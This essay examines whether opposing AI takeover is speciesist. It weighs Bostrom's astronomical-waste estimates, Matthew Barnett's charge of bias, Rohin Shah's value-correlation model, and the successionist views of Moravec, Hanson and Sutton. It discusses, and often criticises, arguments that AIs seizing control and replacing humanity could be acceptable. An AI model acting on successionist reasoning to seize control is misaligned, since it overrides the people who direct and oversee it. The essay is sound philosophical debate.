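# Is It Parochial to Prefer Human Expansion into Space over AI Expansion?

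## The two futures being compared and the charge of bias

Space expansion means the spread of a civilisation from Earth to other planets, then to other stars and perhaps other galaxies. Many people who hope humanity will achieve this also fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world from humans. They tend to regard a takeover as the loss of nearly everything the future could hold. Critics object that a takeover need not stop the expansion, because AIs able to take over the Earth could presumably also build starships and settle the galaxy themselves. The critics argue that preferring the human future is bias in favour of one's own species unless the two futures differ in what they contain.

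In *human-directed expansion*, humans steer the spread through space, or their descendants and machines steer it to carry out what humans want on reflection. In *AI-directed expansion*, AIs steer the spread towards goals that humans did not choose and would not endorse. Researchers call such AIs unaligned or misaligned because they are not trying to do what their makers or humanity want. An unaligned AI need not be malicious, or even bad. Its goals could be ones that a neutral judge would admire, or they could be quite pointless.

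The two futures differ in whose wishes determine how all the matter and energy are used. Neither is defined by whether its inhabitants have biological bodies. Humans might choose to fill most of the reachable universe with digital minds, either human minds running on computers or new kinds of AI that people were glad to create, and a future with AIs in charge might still include a large human population that they keep alive and comfortable.

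### Why the stakes look so large

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put a number on what empty space costs. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and assumed a planet-sized computer around each of its stars, using technology that engineers have at least outlined on paper. The rest is division:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per human brain ≈ 10³⁸ minds

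The supercluster has room for about 10³⁸ human lives per century. A century has some three billion seconds, so every second of delay in settling it loses roughly 10²⁹ potential lives. For readers skeptical of simulated people, Bostrom redid the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still got more than 10¹³ lives per second.

Although this looks like a case for haste, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a delay would forfeit only a tiny fraction of what would be lost by never expanding. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. *Astronomical waste*, a topic note on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum,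 points out that writers now mostly use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from a failed or flawed expansion, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from a late one.

The argument fits most naturally with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it, but it does not require that view. Bostrom allowed for richer accounts of a good life that include relationships, character and beauty, provided that a person's good does not count for less because many others exist, or for much less because it comes later. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, extended the argument to other moral views. If outcomes are ranked by average welfare, a huge future population far outweighs the present one in the average. A moderate "person-affecting" view gives some value to creating happy people, but less than to helping those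 who already exist, and the numbers are so large that this discount hardly matters. Only a strict person-affecting view, on which nobody loses by never being born, removes most of the astronomical stakes.

Whether AI-directed expansion counts as an existential catastrophe depends heavily on the definition used. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. An AI that humans built is, on a plain reading, Earth-originating intelligent life, so this definition leaves the question open. Gottlieb, following later usage, defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of *humanity's* long-term potential, and listed unaligned AI among the threats. This definition nearly implies that AI-directed expansion is a catastrophe, so a person who moves from the first definition to the second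 without noticing has assumed a conclusion that the critics want defended with an argument.

Bostrom's estimate for simulated minds is 10¹⁵ times his estimate for biological ones. In a human-directed future, people who wanted to create as many worthwhile lives as possible would therefore make almost all of them digital. Anyone who defends human-directed expansion by citing the larger number has already accepted that minds on computers count.

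### Speciesism, parochialism and partiality

The critics' vocabulary comes from the animal movement. Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist in Oxford, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, as *Science and Speciesism* recounts, and handed out a leaflet about it around the city. Ryder (2023), in *Speciesism and Painism*, describes speciesism as discrimination against other animals "merely because they are of another species", and compares it with racism and sexism. He thinks the capacity to suffer is what matters, so a given amount of pain matters equally in a sentient robot, an armadillo or a human.

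The philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous. Singer (1975), in *Animal Liberation*, told readers that their attitudes to other species were a prejudice "no less objectionable than prejudice about a person's race or sex". Singer (2023), in *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe*, the Polish translation of a chapter from the book's latest version, defines the basic form of speciesism as a bias towards the interests of one's own species, and against those of others, solely because of species membership. His remedy is equal consideration, which does not require equal treatment. Concern for children means teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may mean only leaving them with other pigs, food and space. A stone has no interests to consider, because nothing we do to it can make it better or worse off.

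Speciesism is giving a being's interests more or less weight solely because of its species. Gottlieb imagines the Korgs, an alien species whose members are conscious but have no concept of themselves. He allows that, on some views of moral weight, humans might permissibly rank their own interests above the Korgs'. Even if that ranking is wrong, it isn't speciesist, because it rests on a missing mental capacity and would apply to any human who lacked the same capacity. Similarly, someone who doubts that AIs are conscious may be mistaken, but the doubt concerns a property that matters in nearly every moral theory.

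Parochialism is broader than speciesism, which is one form of it. It means favouring what is near or familiar without a reason that an outsider could accept. Suppose someone would happily leave the galaxy to digital minds if they remembered Shakespeare and laughed at the jokes we do, but would mind very much if they did not. This preference does not depend on species, but it may still be parochial unless an intelligent alien would have grounds to care about something in those jokes.

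Partiality differs from both because it means openly giving extra weight to one's own people, group or kind. Parents who rescue their own child before a stranger's claim that a parent may put their child first, not that their child is worth more from an impartial point of view. Some cases of partiality are admirable and some are ugly, so calling a preference partial doesn't settle whether it is justified.

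### The charge

With these terms in hand, the charge runs as follows.

1. Species is morally irrelevant in itself.
2. Human-directed and AI-directed expansion differ only in who runs them, unless someone shows a difference in their value content, meaning what each future contains that matters morally, whoever is in charge.
3. A person who prefers one future to the other without showing such a difference is therefore preferring it for the species, or kind, of those who run it.
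4. So that person's preference is a bias.

The four steps apply only to people who prefer human-directed expansion and cannot point to a difference in what the two futures contain. They do not show that the two futures are equally good, or that AI-directed expansion would be good at all. Someone can accept all four steps and still prefer human-directed expansion if they have an argument that unaligned AIs would make a worse universe.

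The argument depends mostly on step 2, where the word "unless" sets a burden of proof. A defender may reasonably ask why we should presume the two futures are equally good. Nobody has observed either future, so nobody can *show* a difference as one could between two existing countries. But people can estimate, and a well-grounded estimate that one future is likely to be better seems enough to clear a person of bias. Critics can answer that the estimate itself needs support, and that a feeling that machines are cold and empty provides little. On the fairest reading, the step requires reasons to expect a difference but not proof of one.

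People who think group membership can matter can also challenge Step 1. The word "speciesism" fits the charge a little awkwardly, because Ryder and Singer use it to talk about the *interests* of those an action affects. A preference about who runs the galaxy need not discount the interests of anyone who lives in it, except the AIs' interest in running it. "Parochialism" is a more exact word for most of what the critics mean.

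Rejecting speciesism does not commit anyone to adding up welfare as Bostrom does, either. Ryder holds that pains and pleasures do not add up across individuals, since nobody experiences the total, and he judges an event by its worst-off sufferer. By that standard, 10³⁸ happy lives do not outweigh one life of agony, whether humans or AIs are in charge. The critics' usual argument combines a ban on species bias with a willingness to add up welfare across a universe. These ideas have separate origins, and a reader can accept either without the other.

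### The swap test

One way to test what a preference rests on is to change one thing and keep everything else the same. Suppose there are two versions of a settled galaxy, both home to many kinds of minds who are curious, mostly happy and fond of one another. Machines that carry out human wishes rule the first, and AIs whose goals no human chose rule the second. The residents' lives are the same in both for as long as the galaxy lasts. Someone who still prefers the first version cares about who rules for its own sake. She can openly admit that this is partiality, but the critics' charge of bias is correct if she claims to be impartial.

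The second swap keeps humans in charge and changes the contents. In one version the stars hold those same flourishing minds, and in the other they hold vast numbers of miserable ones, or nothing that can feel anything. Very few people would be indifferent between the two, and anyone who does care values something besides human control. If a person is indifferent to the first swap but not to the second, any preference she has for human-directed expansion rests on a forecast about contents, which can be wrong without being speciesist.

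The test resembles older ideas that Singer reviews in defence of equal consideration. Henry Sidgwick wrote that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. R. M. Hare required anyone making a moral judgement to imagine being each of those it affects and still want the decision. John Rawls imagined people choosing their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", before they learn what place they will have in it.

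The test has limits. The rulers' own experiences are part of what a future contains, so a fair swap must hold those fixed too, and it is hard to imagine AIs with alien goals having the same inner lives as human-minded rulers. People who think a future's value lies partly in humanity's shaping it will say that changing the rulers always changes the contents. The test can also miss a bias in someone's forecast. For example, a person may sincerely care only about contents but expect AI futures to be barren because machines strike him as strange.

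Some evidence suggests that ordinary moral preferences fail a small version of the first swap. Singer cites experiments by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, who asked people whether they would help a human or a chimpanzee if they could help only one. Even when the researchers described the chimpanzee as having the more advanced mental capacities, 66% chose the human. Caviola's team concluded that people prioritize humans mainly because of speciesism. The finding makes the critics' suspicion more plausible. But it concerns the rescue of a single living creature, where many people would openly defend loyalty to their own kind, and it is weak evidence about the reasons of those who have thought at length about the far future.

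### Harm to living people is a separate matter

A takeover might kill everyone alive, or leave them powerless. Nearly everyone agrees that this would be a terrible wrong, including people who welcome the idea of AI heirs. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox newsletter, describes a talk in which Daniel Faggella suggested that AI might carry the "flame of consciousness" much further than humans can. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Faggella for the more nuanced kind of "successionist", who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction, but notes that this position still allows for digital species to replace humanity as we know it.

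Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote, or about 240 billion years altogether. For someone who cares only about existing people and thinks none of them will live to benefit from space colonization, he put this loss in the same broad range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease. For a total utilitarian, it is a tiny share of the loss, nearly all of which is future lives that would never begin.

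Two imagined cases help separate the harm to people now alive from the question of how the universe's resources should be used in the long run. In the first, AIs leave the whole solar system to a healthy, self-governing humanity and take everything beyond it. Nobody dies or loses anything they now have. Anyone who still thinks this would be a great loss is making a claim about the long-run use of the universe's resources, and the charge of bias is directed at that claim. In the second, AIs kill every human being and then build a civilisation full of joy. The killing would still be a monstrous wrong, but it would not make the later joy any less real. The two issues are connected in one way, because an AI's readiness to kill billions would be evidence about how it would treat other minds later.

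### Four positions

Matthew Barnett and other critics make the charge of bias, arguing that the usual case against AI takeover rests on an undefended preference for the human species. Others hold that some AIs would be worthy successors, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a standard for recognising a good successor. Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, replies that his values are cosmopolitan. He would welcome the flourishing of any mind, however strange, but does not expect that flourishing to come from AIs whose goals nobody chose. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that humans may side with humans without first justifying themselves to an impartial judge.

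## The argument that opposing AI takeover depends on species bias

In 2025, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, made a detailed charge of bias against a common argument for delaying AI. He had pieced the argument together from conversations with effective altruists and from articles and social media posts that call for a pause. Its first premise is Bostrom's claim that even a tiny cut in existential risk outweighs any gain from settling space sooner. The other premises are that AI is an existential risk and that a delay would give researchers time to make it safer. The conclusion is that delay is worthwhile even if people alive now lose a great deal because of it.

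People who use this argument tend to present it as a purely utilitarian calculation. Barnett thinks the calculation doesn't support their conclusion without an unstated attachment to the human species. He acknowledges that effective altruists disagree about AI and that many may reason differently.

### The asteroid and the takeover

Suppose an asteroid large enough to destroy all complex life is about to hit the Earth. If it strikes, no later civilisation will arise here, and none of the 10³⁸ lives per century that Bostrom estimated will ever begin. Barnett agrees that the astronomical waste argument fits this case. An AI takeover could kill every human too, but it would leave the AIs, which could go on to build an intergalactic civilisation of their own. If V stands for the long-run value of a future, the two losses are:

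loss from the asteroid = V(human-directed) − V(empty universe)

loss from the takeover = V(human-directed) − V(AI-directed)

An empty universe has a value of zero, so the asteroid would eliminate all the value of human-directed expansion. The loss from a takeover also depends on the value of AI-directed expansion, which is not part of Bostrom's argument. Anyone who says that a takeover would lose nearly everything assumes that AI-directed expansion would be worth close to nothing, and Barnett complains that people seldom notice they are making this assumption. Neither formula includes the deaths of people alive at the time, which Barnett regards as a devastating tragedy in both cases.

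A much weaker premise would still make takeover an astronomical loss. If AI-directed expansion were worth 99% as much as human-directed expansion, the missing 1% would come to 10³⁶ lives per century, for as long as the galaxies last. But if AI-directed expansion were worth 1% more, a total utilitarian would have to count takeover as an astronomical gain, even after subtracting the deaths. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on which kind of expansion is worth more, and the asteroid case can't establish that.

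Elsewhere Barnett calls the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligent life, including AIs, extremely unlikely over the next several decades. He accepts that longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, should take even a 0.01 percentage point reduction in that risk seriously. But he sees few plausible ways for such an extinction to happen within a century, and thinks working towards a good transition to artificial life is more useful. His position follows from counting AIs as survivors, as Bostrom's original definition of existential risk seems to do.

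### What fills the gap

One could supply the missing number by arguing that AIs will not be conscious, so a universe full of them would contain nobody whose life goes well. Barnett says people often tell him this in conversation, but he has found very few effective altruist articles that argue for it and then connect it to delaying AI. He suspects more articles argue the opposite, as he did in 2024, because many effective altruists accept functionalism, the theory that consciousness depends on the computation a mind performs and not on what the mind is made of.

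Another possible argument is that AIs would be less likely than humans to pursue what a utilitarian wants. Barnett asks for evidence about the goals that advanced AIs will have. Without it, he says, anyone could just as easily assert that AIs will be more utilitarian than people. One critic replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has explicitly made this kind of forecast. This prominent exception suggests that Barnett overstated how rarely the argument appears in the literature, though it doesn't refute his claim, which rests on his own reading rather than a count of articles.

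Barnett infers from the shortage of such arguments that people value the human species as a category, over and above the individuals in it, much as a nationalist might put the survival of the nation above the welfare of those who live there. He reasons that concern for civilisation can't explain the fear of takeover, because civilisation would continue. Nor can concern for living individuals, because he thinks most of them would gain from faster AI progress. A takeover that killed everyone would, however, end the human species.

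This inference is weaker than the asteroid argument. People often hold a view for reasons they have never written down, and many who fear a takeover believe AIs would care about the wrong things. If few of them have defended that belief in print, they may have been careless, but the belief is still a reason that doesn't depend on species.

Many people who write about the far future expect emulated humans, meaning human minds copied into computers, to populate it. They seem content with that, which is a further difficulty for the argument because an emulation has no genes. When a critic raised this, Barnett widened "species" to cover faithful digital copies of evolved minds, and said that preferring these copies to other AIs is still a preference for a species. But an emulated human has human values as well as a human origin, so we can't tell from this preference which of the two people care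 about. We could learn more by asking whether the same people would welcome a digital mind with no human ancestor whose values they admired, and whether they would object if emulations of cruel people ran the galaxy, since someone who answers yes to both is choosing by values.

The EA Survey, a questionnaire for the effective altruism movement, asked whether most of the future's expected value comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological entities. In the whole sample, about 47% disagreed and 22.2% agreed, but among respondents who rated AI risk a top priority, 36.6% agreed and 29.6% disagreed. This is some indirect evidence against the view that worry about AI comes from an attachment to biology. The results are compatible with an attachment to human control, because respondents may have been thinking of digital minds that humans would choose to create.

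### How far the charge reaches

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay because they think AIs will lack morally valuable consciousness, or that misaligned AIs would cause immense suffering. But he claims that the usual case for delay doesn't depend on premises like these. He finds it plausible that AI-controlled futures would be worth about as much as human-controlled ones, though he didn't set out to prove it.

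The charge also applies only to people who say they are reasoning as impartial utilitarians. One critic asked why favouring humans is arbitrary if leaving out rocks and plants is not. Barnett answered, much as Singer does about stones, that rocks and plants have no well-being or preferences, and that it isn't clear that future AIs will lack them. He doesn't believe in objective moral facts and conceded that utilitarianism is also arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral standpoint. Someone who rejects utilitarianism can therefore accept nearly everything Barnett says and still oppose a takeover.

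Another critic argued on utilitarian grounds that preferring human descendants requires no species bias. Preference utilitarianism holds that what matters is whether beings get what they want. Nearly all living humans want humanity to continue, while AIs that haven't been built want nothing, and failing to create them harms no one. The critic compared this to a couple choosing between having a baby and buying a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would suffer from never existing, but the couple want the baby, and that is a reason to have one.

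Barnett doubted that the preference is strong, since people spend most of their income on themselves and their families and save little for distant generations. He also used a thought experiment about humans dying out after a century of utopia to suggest that most people care little about the species as such. The critic replied, reasonably, that people save little for the survival of humanity because they expect their savings to make no difference. A third participant raised a more serious problem. Whether humans or AIs direct the expansion, someone will exist whose preferences can be frustrated. A preference utilitarian must therefore compare how the two populations would fare, which requires the forecast that the example of the baby and the robot was meant to avoid.

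### Whose values count as ours

Some critics thought the missing premise was too obvious to need an article. They reasoned that humans care about many things that AIs probably won't, so a universe under AI control will be worse by our standards. Barnett asked whose standards these are. An individual, the present generation and the whole species over time hold different values, and he expects his own to differ fundamentally from those of most humans. He argued that the critics assume their conclusion if they judge an AI civilisation by how well it matches human values. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sound impartial.

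Barnett's substitution proves less than it first appears to. Suppose a North American says that a good world contains no torture, and that a regime indifferent to torture would be worse by North American standards. Mentioning the continent is odd, but it doesn't make the objection to torture parochial. Similarly, someone might want the universe to contain happy minds of any kind, and call this a human value because humans are the only beings known to hold it. The substitution works against people who think a thing is good *because* humans value it, but not against people who use "human values" as a label for goods they would defend in other terms.

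In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running page of his brief posts, Barnett calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless, from an impartial moral perspective". He would be happy to grant unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who don't share his exact values. He also strongly rejects the values of many humans but still respects their autonomy and legal rights. This is a good argument for letting AIs with unfamiliar goals take part in society, but it does not extend to a takeover, because people who share the world with their children do not expect one child to seize all of it.

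### Generations and successors

The comparison with children leads to what may be Barnett's most original argument. He coined the word "shumanity" for all the humans alive today and used "humanity" for all the humans who could ever exist. The sudden death of shumanity would be a catastrophe by the standards of people alive now. But shumanity will eventually die anyway, its particular mix of values will disappear, and new humans will carry on. Barnett thinks it isn't obvious that replacement by AIs would be much worse than this. Either way, everyone now alive dies, which he considers bad, and successors continue to create value of some kind. Human values might disappear under AI rule, but he denies that value in the impartial utilitarian sense must disappear with them.

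Critics replied that we share far more with our grandchildren than with an AI. They also argued that living people have obligations passed down through contracts, inheritance and less formal understandings between generations, and have no right to trade away their descendants' influence to AI systems. These obligations may justify partiality towards the next few generations. But the critic who raised them thought they weaken greatly with distance, so they offer little guidance on who should settle the galaxy over millions of years.

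Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, made the point about shared values in an earlier exchange with Barnett. He agreed that moral change between human generations could be disastrous, for example if his descendants came to believe that the only glory is in war and had the power to act on that belief across the reachable universe. But he expected his values to correlate more closely with those of future humans than with those of unaligned AIs. This could be true even if values are not innate, because some may suit many human cultures but not AI cultures.

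Shah illustrated the cost of starting afresh with a toy model. Imagine a million possible sets of values, all compatible with humanity's broad moral concepts, and suppose you care about one of them. Current humans hold a random sample of these, which we can take to be a thousand, and yours is among them. An AI that carries out human wishes would then give your values a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI draws its own random sample of S value sets and divides its weight equally among them:

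chance that your values are in the sample × their weight if they are = (S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

The size of the AI's sample cancels out, and your values do a thousand times worse. Nothing in the calculation refers to species. Anyone whose values are already in the present distribution loses from a new draw, and an AI that held one of those thousand sets of values would have the same reason to oppose it.

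Barnett objected that the model greatly overstates how fragile utilitarian values are. An aim such as creating many good conscious experiences is fairly simple, and many kinds of intelligent being might arrive at it independently, as several civilisations might arrive at pyramids. If this aim were as fragile as the model implies, he argued, humans might lose it too, since utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 years ago. Shah replied that he expected AIs to build fewer pyramids, and that simplicity can't fully explain why some humans are utilitarians. Humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and an AI might have none of these.

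Their disagreement became clearer when Barnett listed other changes that would alter human values without obviously making the world worse by utilitarian standards: genetically engineered humans, people uploaded onto computers, and conscious aliens of human intelligence who arrive on Earth through a portal. Shah was broadly comfortable with engineering and uploading. He found the aliens more worrying than unaligned AIs of human-level ability, because humans would have less control over them, but less worrying than unaligned AI in general, because the aliens are not superintelligent. His ranking depends on power, control and closeness of values. Species bias alone would not explain why he placed the aliens between two kinds of AI.

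### Whether AIs would be arbitrary minds

Barnett's best answer to the appeal to correlation is that AI does not resemble Shah's random draw. Developers train AI systems on human writing and then shape their behaviour so that people will want to use them. These AIs will therefore be a particular group of minds, strongly influenced by humans, even if they don't share our exact preferences.

A small change to Shah's model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a probability *q* that an AI's values carry over from the human sample, and otherwise it draws afresh:

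expected weight on your values = *q* × (1 / 1,000) + (1 − *q*) × (1 / 1,000,000)

The AI gives your values a thousandth of the weight that humans do when *q* is zero, and about half the human weight when *q* is one half. Even a fairly unreliable inheritance therefore removes most of the thousandfold gap, so training on human data would greatly weaken Shah's argument if it passes on human values. But an AI can learn from human writing what people mean by cruelty without minding cruelty itself, just as a historian can explain a religion without joining it. Barnett tends to stress that AIs will share our moral concepts, but *q* rises only if they also care about the things those concepts describe.

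The two men also used "unaligned" differently. Barnett meant any AI that doesn't share the preferences of its maker or user. He compared such AIs to employees, who would work for much less if they shared their employer's preferences, but who are generally docile and fit into the surrounding culture. He assumed that companies would keep training AIs to behave acceptably even if every alignment researcher resigned. Shah replied that this sounded like a world where people had been fairly successful at alignment. Shah might well agree with Barnett about AIs of that kind.

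A docile AI employee is unlikely to lead a takeover, however. If most AIs turn out as Barnett expects and a few don't, the few are more likely to seize the universe. Evidence about ordinary AIs, including signs of kindness or utilitarian leanings, is then a poor guide to the AIs that would direct the expansion. Barnett could answer that even those AIs would have learned from human culture. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that their values would be random, but a weaker reason to expect them to be good.

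### What ignorance about AI civilisations supports

One critic accused Barnett of shifting the burden of proof. The critic said it is a strong claim that an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one, and that Barnett can't establish it by calling the alternative speciesist. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, because an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than a human one, and that with so little evidence we should suspend judgement.

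Even if each future were equally likely to be the better one, their expected values could differ. Suppose human-directed expansion is worth 100 and AI-directed expansion has an even chance of being better. If AI-directed expansion is worth 120 when things go well and nothing when they go badly, its expected value is 60. If it is worth 500 when things go well, its expected value is 250. Anyone claiming that the two futures have equal expected value therefore has to argue about the size of the possible gains and losses as well as their odds. Barnett makes one such argument, that AIs could pack more morally valuable experience into each unit of matter than humans do. But humans in charge could also fill space with efficient digital minds, so this favours digital minds over biological ones, not AI rule over human rule.

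Barnett thinks judgement should be suspended, and has said that he has no strong view on whether speeding up AI is harmful on balance from a utilitarian point of view. He was more definite in the exchange with Shah, where he put the probability that alignment work does harm by utilitarian standards at more than 30%, and perhaps more than 40%. He also said that someone who was 60% confident that unaligned AIs would be less utilitarian than humans would hardly be disagreeing with him. If the possible gains and losses are of similar size, a utilitarian who follows expected value should act on that 60%, even though it would be a weak case for most purposes, and on Bostrom's figures the advantage is enormous.

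Barnett rejects this way of deciding. He argues that if a 51% chance of being right were enough to justify a pause, we would change strategy every time a fragile analysis shifted slightly the other way. He would rather rely on effects we can estimate with some confidence, chiefly those on people alive today. This is a sensible safeguard against bad estimates, but it goes beyond simple utilitarian arithmetic, so his opponents can propose safeguards too. One of them argued that humanity should study what AIs want before letting them replace us, especially since nobody can yet reliably tell what an AI is thinking. People can end a delay if the results are encouraging, but they probably could not undo a takeover.

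Barnett replied that delay mainly makes AIs more likely to serve human interests, which may not be best from an impartial point of view. He added that the extra time might entrench human prejudices, and he fears that enforcing a pause would require extensive surveillance and coercion. These are real drawbacks, and a human government could lock in bad values as permanently as an AI could. But he doesn't address another of his critics' points, that some AIs would make better successors than others. An AI with cooperative instincts that came to power peacefully is a better prospect than one that won a violent struggle, so someone with no preference between humans and AIs still has reason to care which AIs take over.

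We are therefore not quite as ignorant as the symmetry argument requires. Human-directed expansion begins with some people who already want other minds to flourish, while AI-directed expansion begins, by definition, with goals that humans would not endorse. This evidence is indirect, and Barnett's point about training data weakens it, but it still favours human direction. Someone whose preference is about as strong as this evidence warrants can answer the charge of bias. Someone who is 99% sure that an AI-run universe would be worthless needs much more evidence, and Barnett can fairly ask where the rest of that confidence comes from.

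## The view that AIs could be worthy successors

Barnett wants people to stop assuming that AIs would do less good with the universe than humans. Some writers go further and think AIs could be worthy heirs to it, a view that critics call successionism. On the unconditional version, AIs are our descendants, and we should be glad for them to inherit the universe whatever they turn out to value. On the conditional version, only some AIs would deserve to inherit it, and the hard part is telling which.

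Only the unconditional version of this view gives us a reason to be relaxed about AI takeover in general. It is also harder to find in print, because writers who seem to hold it usually attach conditions.

### AIs as our descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the comparison with children in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes him as saying that he is less alarmed by future machines than many people are because he considers them our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec is claiming both that the machines come from us and that they resemble us. Any AI that people build comes from us, but many may not resemble us, and it is the resemblance that would give us a reason to be pleased if they settled the galaxy.

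In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a speciesist for worrying about the threat AI posed to humanity. The accusation could show at most that Musk's worry was biased. We can't tell from it whether Page would have welcomed an AI that filled the galaxy with misery, so we don't know which version of the view he held.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants" and that people who compare them to invading aliens are mistaken. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in a person codes for their behaviour and that of their descendants. This was mostly DNA for billions of years, but he thinks that in humans it has mostly been culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers want AIs that can share our world, so they train them to express and value things like laughter,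 friendship, music, law and liberty. Those AIs will tend to pass these traits on to the AIs they help build. AIs therefore carry our genes in Hanson's sense. Because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, he regards an instinct to fight AIs as an evolutionary error.

Hanson's argument and Barnett's argument from training data both require AIs to take on human values as well as human knowledge. Hanson's *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines a thing's descendants as similar future things that it causes, with a similar tendency to cause more. An AI that had read everything humans ever wrote but cared nothing for friendship or liberty would barely qualify, because it would not be very similar to us. What natural selection favours can also differ from what we have reason to want. Selection would favour a man who fathered a thousand children and neglected them all, even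 though he would be a bad father.

Hanson also compares AI to space settlement. Suppose someone wanted to ban people from leaving Earth because those in space would eventually outnumber those at home and might kill them. Hanson thinks this is plainly a mistake, since no space people exist yet and both groups would be our descendants. He sees AIs as descendants who will expand into the space of possible minds. The analogy works well if the settlers leave with roughly the values of the people who stay behind. If only people with no concern for others could survive in space, a ban on leaving would seem much more reasonable.

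Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, argues that our descendants would not share our values even without AI. He assumes that human culture is very malleable, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would now. People alive today could then come into conflict with more powerful humans whose values they found abhorrent. Hanson asked his followers why unaligned AIs worried them more than unaligned humans. Most presumed that humans would still share far more of our values, but he found that they could say little about why.

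Shah's point about correlated values is at least part of an answer, since humans share a biology that AIs lack. Hanson concedes that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans than a whole world that changed gradually. If he is right about the speed of change, one sensible response is to worry about both kinds of descendant. His argument is good against people who fear AI but are complacent about how humans will change, but it gives no reason to think that either future would be good.

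In a related essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson says people are "othering" AIs, by which he means singling them out for suspicion or domination because they seem dangerously different. This may well describe some people's motives, but it doesn't apply to someone who would distrust a human with the same goals.

### Succession as the next stage of the universe

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, he argued that succession is inevitable:

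1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

The fourth step is the weakest, since the cleverest people in a country often work for someone else. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that power will pass to what Sutton calls "digital intelligence or augmented humans". Expansion by augmented humans pursuing what humans want would count as human-directed, so his argument doesn't predict that AIs with goals nobody chose will settle the galaxy. He also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly.

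Sutton nevertheless encourages people to feel good about it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, planets that give rise to life, and now designed entities. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AIs will be able to redesign themselves and one another. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" if we view it as the inevitable next step in the universe's development. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he made much the same case that September.

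However, a later stage isn't necessarily a better one. Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. We may be able to choose how we feel, but that won't affect what the AIs do in space. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of Nazis because they were family. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who holds power, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world is in pretty bad shape now. Patel answered that someone unhappy under the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change was being offered.

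Sutton was more persuasive when he warned against feeling entitled to control the future. He thought it rather aggressive to insist that the whole future must go our way, because people who want different futures will fight. Patel suggested that we could still give AIs good values, as parents teach their children good values without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that any values are universal, but he agreed that parents try to teach general principles. He added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

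He has a matching view of politics. *Sutton warns of risk of centralized control of AI* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports on a talk in Edmonton that May in which Sutton described calls to pause AI, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as attempts at centralised control driven by fear. He prefers decentralised cooperation. An AI that seized the reachable universe without anyone's consent would be an extreme case of centralised control, so most of the takeovers that people fear would violate Sutton's own principles.

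Sutton also argues on moral grounds against keeping AIs under human control. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his claim that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. This may be right, but we could avoid enslaving AIs without giving them control of a galaxy.

Daniel Faggella is more openly selective. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he interviews researchers for a series called "Worthy Successor", and his episode *Richard Sutton* describes the aim as asking how we should "define and create" such a successor. According to the podcast's page for an interview with Hanson, the series explores which posthuman intelligences The Trajectory considers deserving of control over the future. This aim implies that some successors would be unworthy. In his interview, Hanson warned that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably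 give way to a more adaptive one. But adaptiveness is different from worthiness, since a cruel civilisation could outlast a kind one.

### Replacing humans with happier beings

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) offers a more systematic argument. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

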